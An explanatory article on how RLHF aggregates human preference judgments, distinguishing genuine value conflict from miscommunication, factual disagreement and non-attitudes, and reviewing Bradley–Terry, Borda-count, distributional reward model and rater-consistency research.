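# Telling genuine value conflict apart from miscommunication in AI preference aggregation

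## How human judgments become a training target, and why people disagree

In AI alignment, preference aggregation means combining many people's judgments about how an AI system should behave into one training target. Chatbot developers depend on it because nobody has written a formula for what makes a reply good. But people can usually tell which of two replies is better, and a large enough collection of these choices can substitute for a formula.

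People often disagree about which reply is better. Some have misread the instructions, some are mistaken about the facts, and some have no opinion and answer only because the form requires it. Others understand the question and want something different from the system. A developer who just counts the answers treats them all alike, even though only disagreements between people who want different things need someone to decide them.

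### From judgments to a trained model

A *rater* is a person, or a model standing in for one, who judges AI outputs for training or testing. *Preference data* are raters' judgments. Usually a rater sees a prompt with two replies and chooses one. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), for example, sixteen raters read pairs of AI-written research reports. They clicked either "Prefer Report 1" or "Prefer Report 2", with no option for a tie, and gave their main reason in one to three sentences. At least three people judged every pair, and the majority's choice became the label, which the researchers expected to resolve any remaining ambiguity. The guidelines gave raters four qualities to consider but no weights for them, because the researchers wanted the data to capture how people trade such qualities off.

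Other developers collect scores, which may rate a single reply from 1 to 5 or compare a pair on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that some early projects used an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint for a tie, and reduced each answer to A or B before training.

Raters can also judge replies against *written principles* in a safety policy, a constitution or a model specification. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, mentions a DeepMind project whose raters looked for violations of rules such as "Do not offer financial advice". In constitutional AI, a model ranks the replies instead of human raters. Anthropic trains its Claude models towards a written constitution, but states in its system card for Claude Opus 5 that it also works with crowd workers on preference selection and safety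 evaluation. According to Lambert, outsiders do not know how much of the preference data behind the latest models comes from people and how much from other models.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these judgments to train a language model. Developers start with a model that can already answer users' questions and have it write several replies to each of many prompts, which raters then judge. The developers train a second model, called a *reward model*, to predict the raters' choices, so that it can score replies no rater has seen. Finally, the language model writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring replies more likely. Some methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the same choices.

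*Aggregation* is any rule that turns many raters' judgments into one training target. One example is taking the majority vote on each pair of replies. Fitting a reward model to every individual judgment is also aggregation, because the result is still a single score for each reply.

Developers often repeat the cycle, because raters' choices are most useful when they concern what the current model writes. Lambert cites 14 stages of data collection for Meta's Llama 2. He also distinguishes RLHF from a newer kind of training for tasks such as mathematics and coding, where a program can check the answer instead of a rater. Preference data matter most for the remaining questions, such as how cautious or blunt a reply should be, where it is much less surprising that raters disagree.

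### Five causes of disagreement

*Miscommunication* is disagreement that arises because people understood the task, the item or a word differently. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines pairs of replies on which raters disagreed. In one case, a user had typed "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (PostgreSQL is a database program). One reply introduced itself as a server and described its own reliability. The other displayed a command line and asked what to do next. Both replies fit a sensible reading of the request, and a rater's choice depends on which reading the rater has in mind. The wording of the instructions can also cause miscommunication. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) observes that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. These raters could disagree about a reply only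 because they understand the word differently.

*Factual disagreement* arises from different beliefs about what is true or what an output will cause. Another pair of replies that split raters in Zhang and colleagues' collection concerned an algorithm in number theory. One reply proposed the sieve of Eratosthenes, which lists prime numbers and does not solve the user's problem. A rater who knows the sieve will mark that reply down, while one who has never heard of it may find the reply clear and confident. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of arguments about AI risk, distinguishes disagreements over particular facts, over how the world works, and over which outcomes are desirable. Evidence could in principle settle the first two kinds.

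A *non-attitude* is an answer from someone who has no settled view on the question. The idea goes back to the political scientist Philip Converse, who reported in 1964 that, on several political issues, people's answers to the same survey question at different times were only weakly related. Ghafouri and colleagues found an extreme case in chatbot ratings, where one rater scored the same exchange 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In the exchange, the user wrote "Hello" and the chatbot offered its help. We can't infer anything about the rater's values from those scores. People also form judgments on the spot from whatever they happen to notice. These judgments fall between non-attitudes and firm opinions, and they carry some information.

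*Value conflict* is disagreement about what is good or right that remains when the parties share the facts and the meaning of the question. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) provides a plausible example. Three psychiatrists used the same rubric to rate 360 AI-written replies about mental health problems, and they diverged most on suicide and self-harm. Interviews revealed different clinical philosophies, which prioritised safety, keeping the person engaged, or cultural context. The researchers conclude that better measurement would not remove the disagreement, which seems right for part of it. But a psychiatrist who favours a gentle reply may also predict that a blunt one will drive the patient away. That is a belief about consequences, and the psychiatrists could not check it from an isolated piece of text.

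Matters of taste count as value conflict under this definition, and many of them are harmless. Zhang and colleagues found that raters disagreed about whether a 356-word or a 53-word answer was better when a user asked whether to give a gold or silver necklace as a gift. A chatbot can give different users answers of different lengths, but it is harder to see how its response to the same suicidal user could satisfy all the psychiatrists.

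*Conflict of interest* is a clash in which one party's gain from a decision is another's loss, whatever their values. Suppose a user asks a chatbot for the contents of a paywalled newspaper article. One reply retells the whole article, and the other gives two sentences and sends the user to the newspaper's site. A rater who writes for the newspaper stands to lose income if chatbots learn to retell whole articles, while a rater who reads a lot of news stands to save a subscription fee. The two may fully agree that journalists deserve pay and still choose different replies.

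A rater who wants a particular outcome may also have reason to answer insincerely. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) formally defines a procedure as strategyproof if raters gain nothing by misreporting their preferences. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) reports that Kleine Buening and colleagues have shown that RLHF is not strategyproof when raters' choices contain some randomness. A rater can steer the finished model by changing how often they favour one kind of reply over another. This works just as well for a rater with strong principles as for one with money at stake, so insincere answers are poor evidence of which kind of conflict is present.

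### Why the cause matters

Value conflicts and conflicts of interest are *real conflicts*, and they need a different response from the other causes of disagreement on the list. If raters misunderstood the question, the developer should write better instructions and ask again. If they hold different beliefs about the facts, evidence may bring them to agree. If a rater had no real view, the developer should leave the answer out of the count, or at least give it less weight. In a real conflict, somebody has to decide, preferably openly.

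*Clarification* is any step that gives people missing context, a definition, a fact or another party's reasons before they judge again. *Adjudication* means settling a real conflict by a stated procedure that identifies the options, who decides and which side loses.

Misdiagnosing why raters disagree can cost them their pay. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, distinguish errors, where a rater did not follow the instructions, from ambiguity, where the instructions do not settle the answer, and from impossibility, where the item contains too little information. They cite research on managers who always treated low agreement as a sign of error, rejected the work of large numbers of raters and declined to pay them. If the instructions were ambiguous, new raters would have had the same problem.

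Published advice on real differences in values is less uniform. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) calls for deliberation about how to accommodate the different perspectives. Harvey and colleagues list better instructions and a refined set of categories, the same fixes they list for ambiguity. Both can be sound advice, depending on what the developer wants raters for.

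Coyne separates three roles that raters can play. They may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for. They may supply evidence about some fact or about what the community thinks. Or they may have a degree of authority, as representatives of the public, to determine how the system behaves. When OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they answered raters' questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. For that purpose, an instruction that states the company's view is a good way to end a disagreement over values in the data, though the raters may privately still disagree.

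The same instruction would ruin a project meant to find out what people themselves prefer. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes one such project, which told 3,603 raters in five countries to rely solely on their own opinion. Many instructions don't specify whose standards raters should use. Coyne points out that OpenAI's raters also had to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but weren't told whether to apply company policy, community standards or their own sense of the words. Raters who resolve that question differently will disagree even if their values are identical, so the unclear role is itself a source of miscommunication.

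The line between an unclear rule and a conflict of values is not always sharp. Oesterling and colleagues give the example of a principle asking for outputs that encourage "freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood". Raters could reasonably ask what that means, but any answer precise enough to help them would favour some people's understanding of freedom or equality over others'. Whoever writes the answer therefore makes a choice about values, even if they seem to be only explaining a phrase.

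### One hundred raters and a false claim

Oesterling and colleagues examined a conversation that shows several of these causes together. A user argued that the Earth is flat and surrounded by a wall of ice. The chatbot responded kindly, spoke about the wonders of nature and then asked whether the user had seen Mount Everest. Millennial raters viewed the change of subject as unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. In other conversations from the same dataset, some raters labelled an exchange unsafe because of what the user wrote, although they were supposed to judge only the chatbot's reply.

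Suppose 100 raters compare two replies to a user who says something false. Reply A politely changes the subject, and reply B corrects the user directly. Sixty raters prefer A and 40 prefer B. These numbers and the breakdown below are invented, and a real developer would not have the breakdown at the outset.

| What lies behind the vote | Raters | Prefer A | Prefer B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Judged the user's message instead of the reply | 20 | 4 | 16 |
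| Have no settled view | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Wrongly believe that changing the subject makes users drop the falsehood | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Have settled values | 50 | 31 | 19 |
| **Total** | **100** | **60** | **40** |

The 20 raters who judged the user's message are a case of miscommunication. They were reacting to the falsehood, and most of them picked the reply that opposed it. The ten with no settled view produced non-attitudes, which happen to cancel out. Another 20 chose A because they expected it to work. That expectation is false in the example, and some of them might well choose B if they knew that. The example contains no conflict of interest. It also gives each rater only one reason, whereas a real rater could both misread the task and be wrong about the facts.

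That leaves 50 people who understood the task and have the facts right. Of these, 31 think a chatbot should not correct someone who hasn't asked to be corrected, and 19 think it should not leave a false statement uncorrected. Clearer instructions about which text to judge, or better evidence about what users do after a change of subject, would give neither side a reason to change its view.

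## How combining judgments discards the reason for a disagreement

A developer who receives those 100 votes sees 60 choices of reply A and 40 of reply B, without the breakdown. To turn such votes into scores, most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things that people compare two at a time. Each reply has a score, r, and the difference between two scores determines how likely a rater is to prefer one reply to the other:

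P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Equal scores give each reply a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 point gives A a 73% chance, and a lead of 3 points gives it 95%. Training adjusts the scores so that the formula's predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. If the developer has only this one pair and can set the scores freely, the best fit predicts 60% for A, which corresponds to a gap of r_A − r_B = ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.405.

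That calculation uses only the shares. The gap would still be 0.405 if all 100 raters had the same values and 40 of them had misread the question, or if nobody had a settled view and people clicked slightly more often on whichever reply was on the left.

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that anonymous forced choices cannot reveal what kind of disagreement produced them, however many are collected. The proof assumes that a rater may prefer A, prefer B or have no strict preference, and that raters with no strict preference choose at random. A 60–40 split could then come from a population in which 80% have no strict preference and the other 20% all favour A, from two firm camps, or from raters who are all alike and choose A six times out of ten. Depending on which population is real, a developer might want to average out the noise, build different versions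 for different users or ask a further question. Repeating questions and adding a "neither" button would tell these populations apart. But the researchers note that even a lasting division between camps may come from two settled ways of reading the task.

### Taking the majority first

Many developers simplify the votes before fitting a model. If they keep only the majority's choice, a 60–40 split and a 100–0 vote both become the label "A is better". Even in the 100–0 vote, raters may agree for opposite reasons. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that this simplification amounts to the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many head-to-head majorities they win, however narrow. The fitted gap then keeps growing as training continues, instead of settling at 0.405, unless other data or a penalty on large scores limits it.

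*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a more elaborate filter, used for an NVIDIA dataset of over 40,000 comparisons. Three to five raters scored each pair from −3 (the first reply is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero. The team kept the three scores that agreed most and averaged them. Suppose five raters give −3, −2, 1, 2 and 2. The three closest scores are 1, 2 and 2, so the dataset records that the second reply is better and omits two clear preferences for the first.

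If even the three closest scores differed by more than 2 points, the team dropped the pair, explaining that the task was "overly subjective" or that raters had missed something important. The filter removes both kinds of pair without distinguishing them. The team asked every rater for a short written reason, but the recorded preference comes from the scores alone. Filtering also makes a dataset look less controversial. Agreement among the remaining scores was 0.89, where 1 is perfect, and the researchers attribute this partly to the filter.

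### Scores that behave like votes

A real reward model scores many replies to the same prompt, and each score depends on how that reply fares against all the others. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) works out what happens when raters' choices depend on "hidden context", which is anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the model's input. Hidden context includes a rater's values, income, lapses of judgment and reading of the instructions.

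They proved that the fitted scores rank replies in the same order as a *Borda count*, a voting rule that here ranks each reply by its average chance of beating the other replies. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. At the best fit, the model's predicted win rate for each reply, averaged over its opponents, equals the actual average. Raising a reply's score raises its predicted win rate against every opponent, so the reply with the higher actual average must have the higher score. The proof assumes unlimited data and a separate, freely adjustable score for each reply.

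Adding a third reply to the earlier example shows how this affects a disagreement. Reply A changes the subject, B corrects the user and C lectures the user at length. Sixty percent of raters dislike confrontation and rank the replies A, B, C. The other 40% think silence is the worst option and rank them B, C, A. If raters compare every pair equally often, the fitted scores (with A set to zero) are as follows.

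| Reply | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average | Fitted score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A: changes the subject | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| B: corrects the user | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 0.31 |
| C: lectures the user | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | −1.24 |

B now has the highest score, although a majority of raters prefers A to each of the others. The scores imply that 58% of raters prefer B to A, when 60% prefer A. The result changed because the developer added C, which every rater ranks below B, and not because any rater changed their mind about A and B.

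*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known failures of Borda counts, which can pass over an option that beats every other head to head. B may still be a reasonable compromise, since nobody ranks it last. Halpern and colleagues say the rule favours broadly acceptable options, and mention the old complaint that it rewards blandness. Whether or not B is a good compromise, a developer who chooses a voting rule settles a dispute between the two groups, and can do so without noticing. The theorem applies whatever the hidden context is, so B would still win if the 40% had ranked A last because they misunderstood it.

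### Small gains and large losses

Votes also leave out how much is at stake for each person. Suppose that, compared with B, reply A makes 60% of users better off by 1 unit and the other 40% worse off by 10. If everyone votes for what suits them, A wins 60–40 and scores 0.405 higher. But choosing A over B changes average welfare by 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 10 = −3.4, so B is better on average. If the minority would lose only 0.1, the votes would be the same, but choosing A would raise average welfare by 0.56.

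Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions and learns from its mostly wealthy customers. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This is slightly better for the majority and much worse for students who need the money. The researchers prove that no method that uses only comparisons between replies can always recover each reply's average benefit.

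The arithmetic depends on raters always choosing what is better for them. If they chose with the randomness in the Bradley–Terry formula, people with 1 unit at stake would pick A only 73% of the time, and people with 10 at stake would almost never pick it. A would get about 44% of the votes and lose. So strong preferences can affect the votes, but the votes can't be used to measure how strong they are, because someone who stands to lose 100 units votes almost exactly like someone who stands to lose 10. Halpern and colleagues report the general result that populations with different average welfare can produce identical votes.

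Giving extra weight to whoever has the most at stake would be a risky fix. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, and raters would have a reason to exaggerate. A developer would also need to know whether the 40% really stand to lose 10 units or are mistaken about what A would do.

### What divides raters in practice

Zhang and colleagues studied how common disagreement is in real preference data and what it is about. They obtained the individual judgments behind two datasets that had been public only in aggregated form. In MultiPref, four raters compared each of about 10,000 pairs of replies and could call a tie. In HelpSteer2, three to five raters scored each reply from 1 to 5, and the researchers inferred preferences for about 12,000 pairs from the differences in scores. They counted a pair as diverging if raters preferred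 different replies, unless all the preferences were slight or ties. By this measure, raters diverged on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

The researchers then read samples of the diverging pairs and sorted the causes into ten categories in four classes. The percentages add up to more than 100 because one pair can have several causes.

| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
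|---|---|---:|---:|
| Task underspecification | Replies answer different sensible readings of the prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One reply complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
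| Refusals | Both replies refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Hallucinations, degenerate output and other errors | 14% | 24% |

They conclude that most disagreement comes from individual predilections, and less of it from errors. This is good evidence against treating all dissent as noise, but weaker evidence about why any particular rater dissented, because the researchers inferred the causes from the text and their categories mostly describe how the two replies differ. In one MultiPref pair, for example, a user asks for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One reply rejects the idea and the other starts listing ways. Raters who disagree about these replies may have different moral views about animals, or different beliefs about whether mild punishment harms them, but either disagreement would be categorized under safety. Three of the researchers also independently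 labelled the same 50 pairs from each dataset, and their agreement was only moderate (0.59 and 0.58, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance).

The researchers then trained reward models on both datasets and tested them on 500 new pairs from each. On MultiPref, a Bradley–Terry model trained on majority labels gave its preferred reply an average 79% chance of winning where raters agreed, and 80% where they diverged. Training on every individual judgment instead lowered these figures to 67% and 66%, making the model less confident about both kinds of pair. On HelpSteer2, it was 3 or 4 percentage points less confident about diverging pairs.

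A Bradley–Terry model that can set scores freely gives an evenly divided pair a gap of zero, but this model hadn't been trained on any votes for the test pairs. It had to predict from the text alone whether people would disagree, and it had mainly been trained to predict which kinds of reply tend to win. Language models acting as raters had the same difficulty. They picked a winner in 74% of the diverging MultiPref pairs and 73% of the pairs with strong agreement.

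### Scores with a spread

One response is to have the reward model predict a range of scores. Siththaranjan and colleagues introduced such *distributional reward models* for preference learning with hidden context. The simplest version predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each reply. A large σ means that some people would probably score the reply much higher than others would. The chance that a rater prefers A is then

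P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ converts its input into a probability using the normal distribution. They tested the idea on an Anthropic dataset in which some raters had chosen the more helpful reply and others the more harmless one. In models trained on either half alone, the text of the replies explained 89% or 77% of the variation in scores. In a model trained on both halves it explained only 53%, so the method had detected that something was missing. The researchers also tested the models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A standard reward model preferred the harmful reply 25% of the time. Another version of their model, which judged each reply by the low end of its range, did so 13% of the time.

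The spread was useful, but the developers had asked the raters different questions, so it didn't show that the raters had different values. Without the labels for the two halves of the data, no one could have told from a large σ whether the raters had a moral dispute or had answered different questions.

Zhang and colleagues improved the training method by using the strength of raters' preferences. A difference of less than 0.5 between two scores counts as a tie, 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant one. They then measured how often a model ranked a diverging pair as more divisive than a pair with strong agreement. Guessing would be right half the time. The standard models were right 44% to 49% of the time, while the new model was right 62% of the time on MultiPref and 58% on HelpSteer2. The new model also predicted which reply raters preferred as well as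 the standard models did. A related model that predicted the whole spread of 1-to-5 scores reached 65% on HelpSteer2.

These gains are modest, and a person still has to read the flagged items. The researchers used a distributional model to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a collection of real user requests, but had to read them to find out what was wrong. For 21 of the prompts, some replies complied and others refused, and another eight prompts were unclear.

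Later researchers have mostly tried to measure the spread more accurately. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out that simple choices can't determine μ and σ separately. If A has a mean of 1, B has a mean of 0 and both have a standard deviation of 1, about 76% of raters should prefer A. Multiplying all the means and standard deviations by ten doesn't change that prediction. They solve this by adding two labels to each reply, one for whether it clears a low bar for quality and one for whether it clears a high bar. With these labels, a reward model trained on MultiPref scored 78% to 82% on a standard test of reward models, against 72% for a Bradley–Terry model. But the extra labels came from other AI models and contain no information about the original raters' reasons.

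The shape of the spread in ratings can also help explain a disagreement. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports that ratings in the same two datasets often form separate clusters, which a single mean and standard deviation would hide. Two clusters look more like two groups of raters who disagree than like careless rating, though the groups could still be interpreting "helpful" differently.

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) takes nearly the opposite view of the same datasets. It estimates each rater's reliability so that training can rely less on the unreliable ones. The average reliability was 0.65 for MultiPref, with a long tail of raters below 0.4. Some of these raters may well have been careless, but if a reliability score depends on how often a rater agrees with the others, someone with a consistent minority view will also get a low score.

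### When raters would accept both replies

A split vote can also appear when nobody objects to either reply. Suppose all 100 raters would be happy with both A and B but must choose one, and 60 pick A because it is a little shorter. The reward gap is again 0.405, and the vote looks like a dispute. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, call this kind of variation "forced choice selection effects". They distinguish it from lapses of attention and from real differences in how people interpret a task. They suggest letting raters tick every answer they consider reasonable instead.

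Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried a similar format with 20 participants in Malaysia. Each of 107 prompts had three AI-written replies, and three people marked each reply as acceptable or not. *Hidden Consensus*, their paper, gives the date of Malaysia's independence as an example. One answer is 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, and another is 1963, when Malaya joined Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. A Malaysian could accept either answer, and a forced choice between them would hide that.

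On 85 of the prompts (79%), at least two replies were acceptable to a majority of raters. On one of these, about solidarity with Gaza at work, all three raters accepted a reply that gave pragmatic advice, and two accepted another that weighed moral principle against career obligations. A developer who kept only the most accepted reply would have discarded the second.

The 79% figure doesn't show that people converged on the same replies. Participants accepted 65% of all the replies, and if they had accepted replies at random at that rate, about 80% of the prompts would still have had two or more with majority support. The reasons participants wrote down do suggest that they thought about many of their choices. The more relevant result here is that individual participants accepted more than one reply 70% of the time.

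Chua and colleagues argue that a clear winner under forced choice can be an artifact of the format. Their participants didn't also make forced choices, so the study cannot show how often the format would have produced a split vote. People who accept two replies may also still prefer one of them. A psychiatrist, for example, might consider two replies to a suicidal user acceptable but think one is much better.

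This problem probably explains little of the disagreement that Zhang and colleagues found. Raters could call a tie in MultiPref and give equal scores in HelpSteer2, and the researchers excluded pairs on which every rater had only a slight preference. It matters more for datasets without a tie option, such as the sixteen raters' comparisons of AI-written research reports.

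## Testing whether an answer is stable and whether the question meant the same to everyone

Two raters have a value conflict only if each holds a view and both understood the question the same way. A developer can check whether a rater holds a view by asking the question again. It is harder to check whether both raters understood the question the same way, because a rater can misunderstand a question the same way every time.

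### Asking the same rater again

Ghafouri and colleagues describe four repeat tests in which nothing relevant changes, so a rater with a settled view should give the same or a matching answer.

| What the rater judges again | What a conflicting answer suggests |
|---|---|
| The same item at another time | No settled view |
| The same content in other words | A judgment formed on the spot |
| The same items in another order | Haste or inattention |
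| Other items that involve the same value | No coherent position, or a real view that is still forming |

Asking people the same question again later is meant to detect non-attitudes, which are answers from people who have no real opinion on the question. Converse inferred that non-attitudes exist from people's unstable survey answers. People give these answers to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. When a survey adds an "I don't know" option, the distribution of answers can change dramatically.

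The wording test checks for *constructed preferences*, judgments people form on the spot, which the psychologist Paul Slovic described in 1995. In experiments, people have chosen one option over another and then given the rejected option the higher score. They also choose differently when they read about a "90% survival rate" instead of a "10% mortality rate". If a rater prefers a reply in 75% of contexts, Ghafouri and colleagues consider it defensible to train on this as a weak preference.

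Their other two types of response are *measurement artifacts*, which come from confusion about the task or careless reading, and *genuine preferences*. They recommend asking better questions when preferences are constructed, and fixing the instructions or screening raters when there are artifacts. Only genuine preferences should count fully as training data.

Someone who fails a repeat test may still have values at stake. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, given eight facts about each, such as years on the waiting list and number of dependent children. Each session had 60 choices, and six of them came up twice in every session, with the order of the facts and the patients' positions shuffled. Among the 404 people who completed at least three sessions, 6% to 20% of answers to a repeated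 case differed from the person's usual choice.

People wavered more on cases with considerations on both sides, and somewhat more when they took longer to decide. Their wavering looks more like a sign of difficulty than of carelessness. Some participants also relied increasingly on whichever fact mattered most to them. They may have been tired, or their views may have become clearer with practice. Keswani and colleagues point out that a developer should ignore changes caused by tiredness and respect changes that reflect clearer views, but can't distinguish them from people's choices alone.

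Raters can also give stable answers and still disagree with each other. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters judged pairs of AI replies on a five-point scale and later saw some pairs again in reversed order. Their scores changed by only 0.21 to 0.33 points on average. But the correlation between raters was 0.69 for judgments about form and 0.45 for judgments about meaning, so unstable answers probably explain only part of their disagreement.

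AI raters need repeat tests too. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, had nine language models answer ten questions about how hateful online comments were, and then reversed the order of the questions. Reversing the order significantly affected the answers of the four least capable models. For one of them, GPT-OSS 120B, it cut the odds of choosing the next more hateful answer by almost half.

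### Repeated ratings in PRISM and PluriHarms

Few preference datasets contain the repeated items that these tests require, but Ghafouri and colleagues found two that could be used. In PRISM, people converse with chatbots and score the replies on a 100-point scale. In PluriHarms (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026, *PLURIHARMS*), 100 people rated how harmful each of 150 prompts was, from 0 to 100.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for similar prompts rated by the same person, and called a pair of ratings inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. They chose 15 because it is about one standard deviation of the shifts in a rater's scores. However steady the raters are, a threshold set this way always labels a fair number of pairs inconsistent, about a third if the shifts follow a normal distribution.

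| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---:|---:|
| Pairs of ratings | 683 | 673 |
| Inconsistent pairs | 136 (20%) | 240 (36%) |
| Median rater's share of inconsistent pairs | 56% | 37% |

These rates overstate how often people contradicted themselves. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 had identical replies. In the other 71, the rater may have liked one reply better. The median of 56% is also hard to reconcile with an overall rate of 20%. The median seems to come from a much larger pool of 43,933 pairs, 55% of which were inconsistent.

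The PluriHarms ratings cover seven pairs of prompts. In four pairs, the researchers considered one prompt more harmful than the other. For instance, they expected a request for students' personal details to score higher than a question about how a school records grades. By the definitions in their appendix, about 106 of the 240 inconsistent ratings differed in the direction they expected.

The other three pairs of prompts are a better test, because a researcher judged that both prompts in each pair made the same request, though only one person made that judgment. Raters' scores differed by more than 30 points in 17% of these cases. One pair asked how to manipulate the boron levels in a nuclear reactor while overriding its safety systems, and one rater scored the two versions 100 and 0. The researchers take this as a sign of constructed preferences. But one version was about ignoring alarms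 and the other about maximizing power output, so a rater might have imagined a saboteur in one case and an engineer in the other.

Some raters also reversed the expected order. One gave 100 to a prompt about children tormenting a cat and 6 to a more graphic version. Reversals of more than 15 points made up 8% of ratings on the four unequal pairs, and the researchers interpret them as non-attitudes.

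### The 44 repeated cases

For their strictest test of stability over time, Ghafouri and colleagues kept only the PRISM cases in which the same person had scored the same reply from the same model to the same prompt more than once. In the 44 cases that remained, the scores differed by 15 to 90 points, with an average of 35. They coded each case for the type of content, the quality of the reply, the pattern of scores, whether the criteria for judging the reply conflicted, and whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference about it. They then assigned each case to one of their four types.

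| Type | Cases | Example | Scores |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | A correct answer about whether one can bury a geocache | 89, 15 |
| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 (9%) | A reply that only repeated the user's question | 47, 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | A reply agreeing that no one who leads an insurrection can be good | 63, 85 |

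The 57% figure applies only to this sample. The researchers selected cases in which the scores differed, and they acknowledge that the sample can't show how common non-attitudes are among all ratings. The content was also unusual. Eighteen of the 44 cases were greetings, thanks and similar exchanges, perhaps because a greeting is more likely than a moral question to get exactly the same reply twice. Eight more were factual. Only four involved contested values, and the researchers classified none of those as non-attitudes.

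The researchers classified all 18 generic exchanges as non-attitudes, and they see this link between content and type as support for their scheme. But the kind of content was one of the things they considered when classifying each case, so the link was partly built in. They also admit that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can produce the same scores.

When items are selected because raters disagreed on them, the raters may agree more the second time even if nothing has been clarified. For *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two raters rescored 250 texts, including texts on which their first scores had been more than 50 points apart. Their new scores correlated with each other at 0.68, which was higher than either rater's correlation with their own earlier scores. Some of this convergence is expected by chance, because a pair of scores picked for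 being far apart is likely to include an unusually high or low one. A developer who clarifies disputed items and asks again can therefore credit the clarification with agreement that would have appeared anyway.

### What a filter for inconsistency removes

Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out the more inconsistent PluriHarms raters changed the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts and shifted the mean rating by 13 points. These are their most striking results, but they use a different measure of inconsistency.

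For this analysis, they sorted the prompts into themes such as self-harm and privacy, and calculated how much each rater's scores varied within a theme:

inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within a theme / average variance of random sets of the same rater's scores

Each random set contains as many prompts as the theme. A ratio near 1 means that a rater's scores vary as much within a theme as across randomly chosen prompts. The researchers treat this as a sign of weak or absent preferences.

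A rater who reads carefully can also get a high ratio. Suppose one rater gives five prompts about weapons 80, 85, 85, 90 and 90, because the topic alarms them. Another gives the same prompts 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, depending on what the user wants to know. If both raters' scores vary equally over the whole dataset, the second rater gets the higher ratio. Raters can make many such distinctions in PluriHarms. To create it, Li and colleagues had a language model write 11 versions of each of 5,692 prompts, from benign to clearly harmful, and then selected 150 that covered the whole range.

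The researchers split the raters at the median ratio. The less consistent half gave harm scores that were 13.19 points lower on average than the other half's. If the halves are equally large, dropping one would therefore move the overall mean by only about 6.6 points.

To get the majority labels, they simulated panels of five raters and counted a prompt as harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50. Panels from the more consistent half of raters labeled 17 prompts differently than panels drawn from everyone, and panels from the less consistent half labeled 11 differently. If the simulation covered all 150 prompts, 17 is only 11% of them. The two counts total 28, or 18.7%, so the published figure may combine both comparisons.

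The filter mostly removes people who see less harm. Ghafouri and colleagues found that age, gender, politics and other traits hardly predicted a rater's inconsistency ratio, so the filter would probably not exclude a particular demographic group. It could still exclude a viewpoint, because raters who gave lower harm scores on average tended to have higher inconsistency ratios (a correlation of −0.65). Someone who sincerely believes that adults should be able to ask about dangerous subjects will tend to give lower scores. A developer who drops such raters for poor data quality may be settling a value conflict without noticing.

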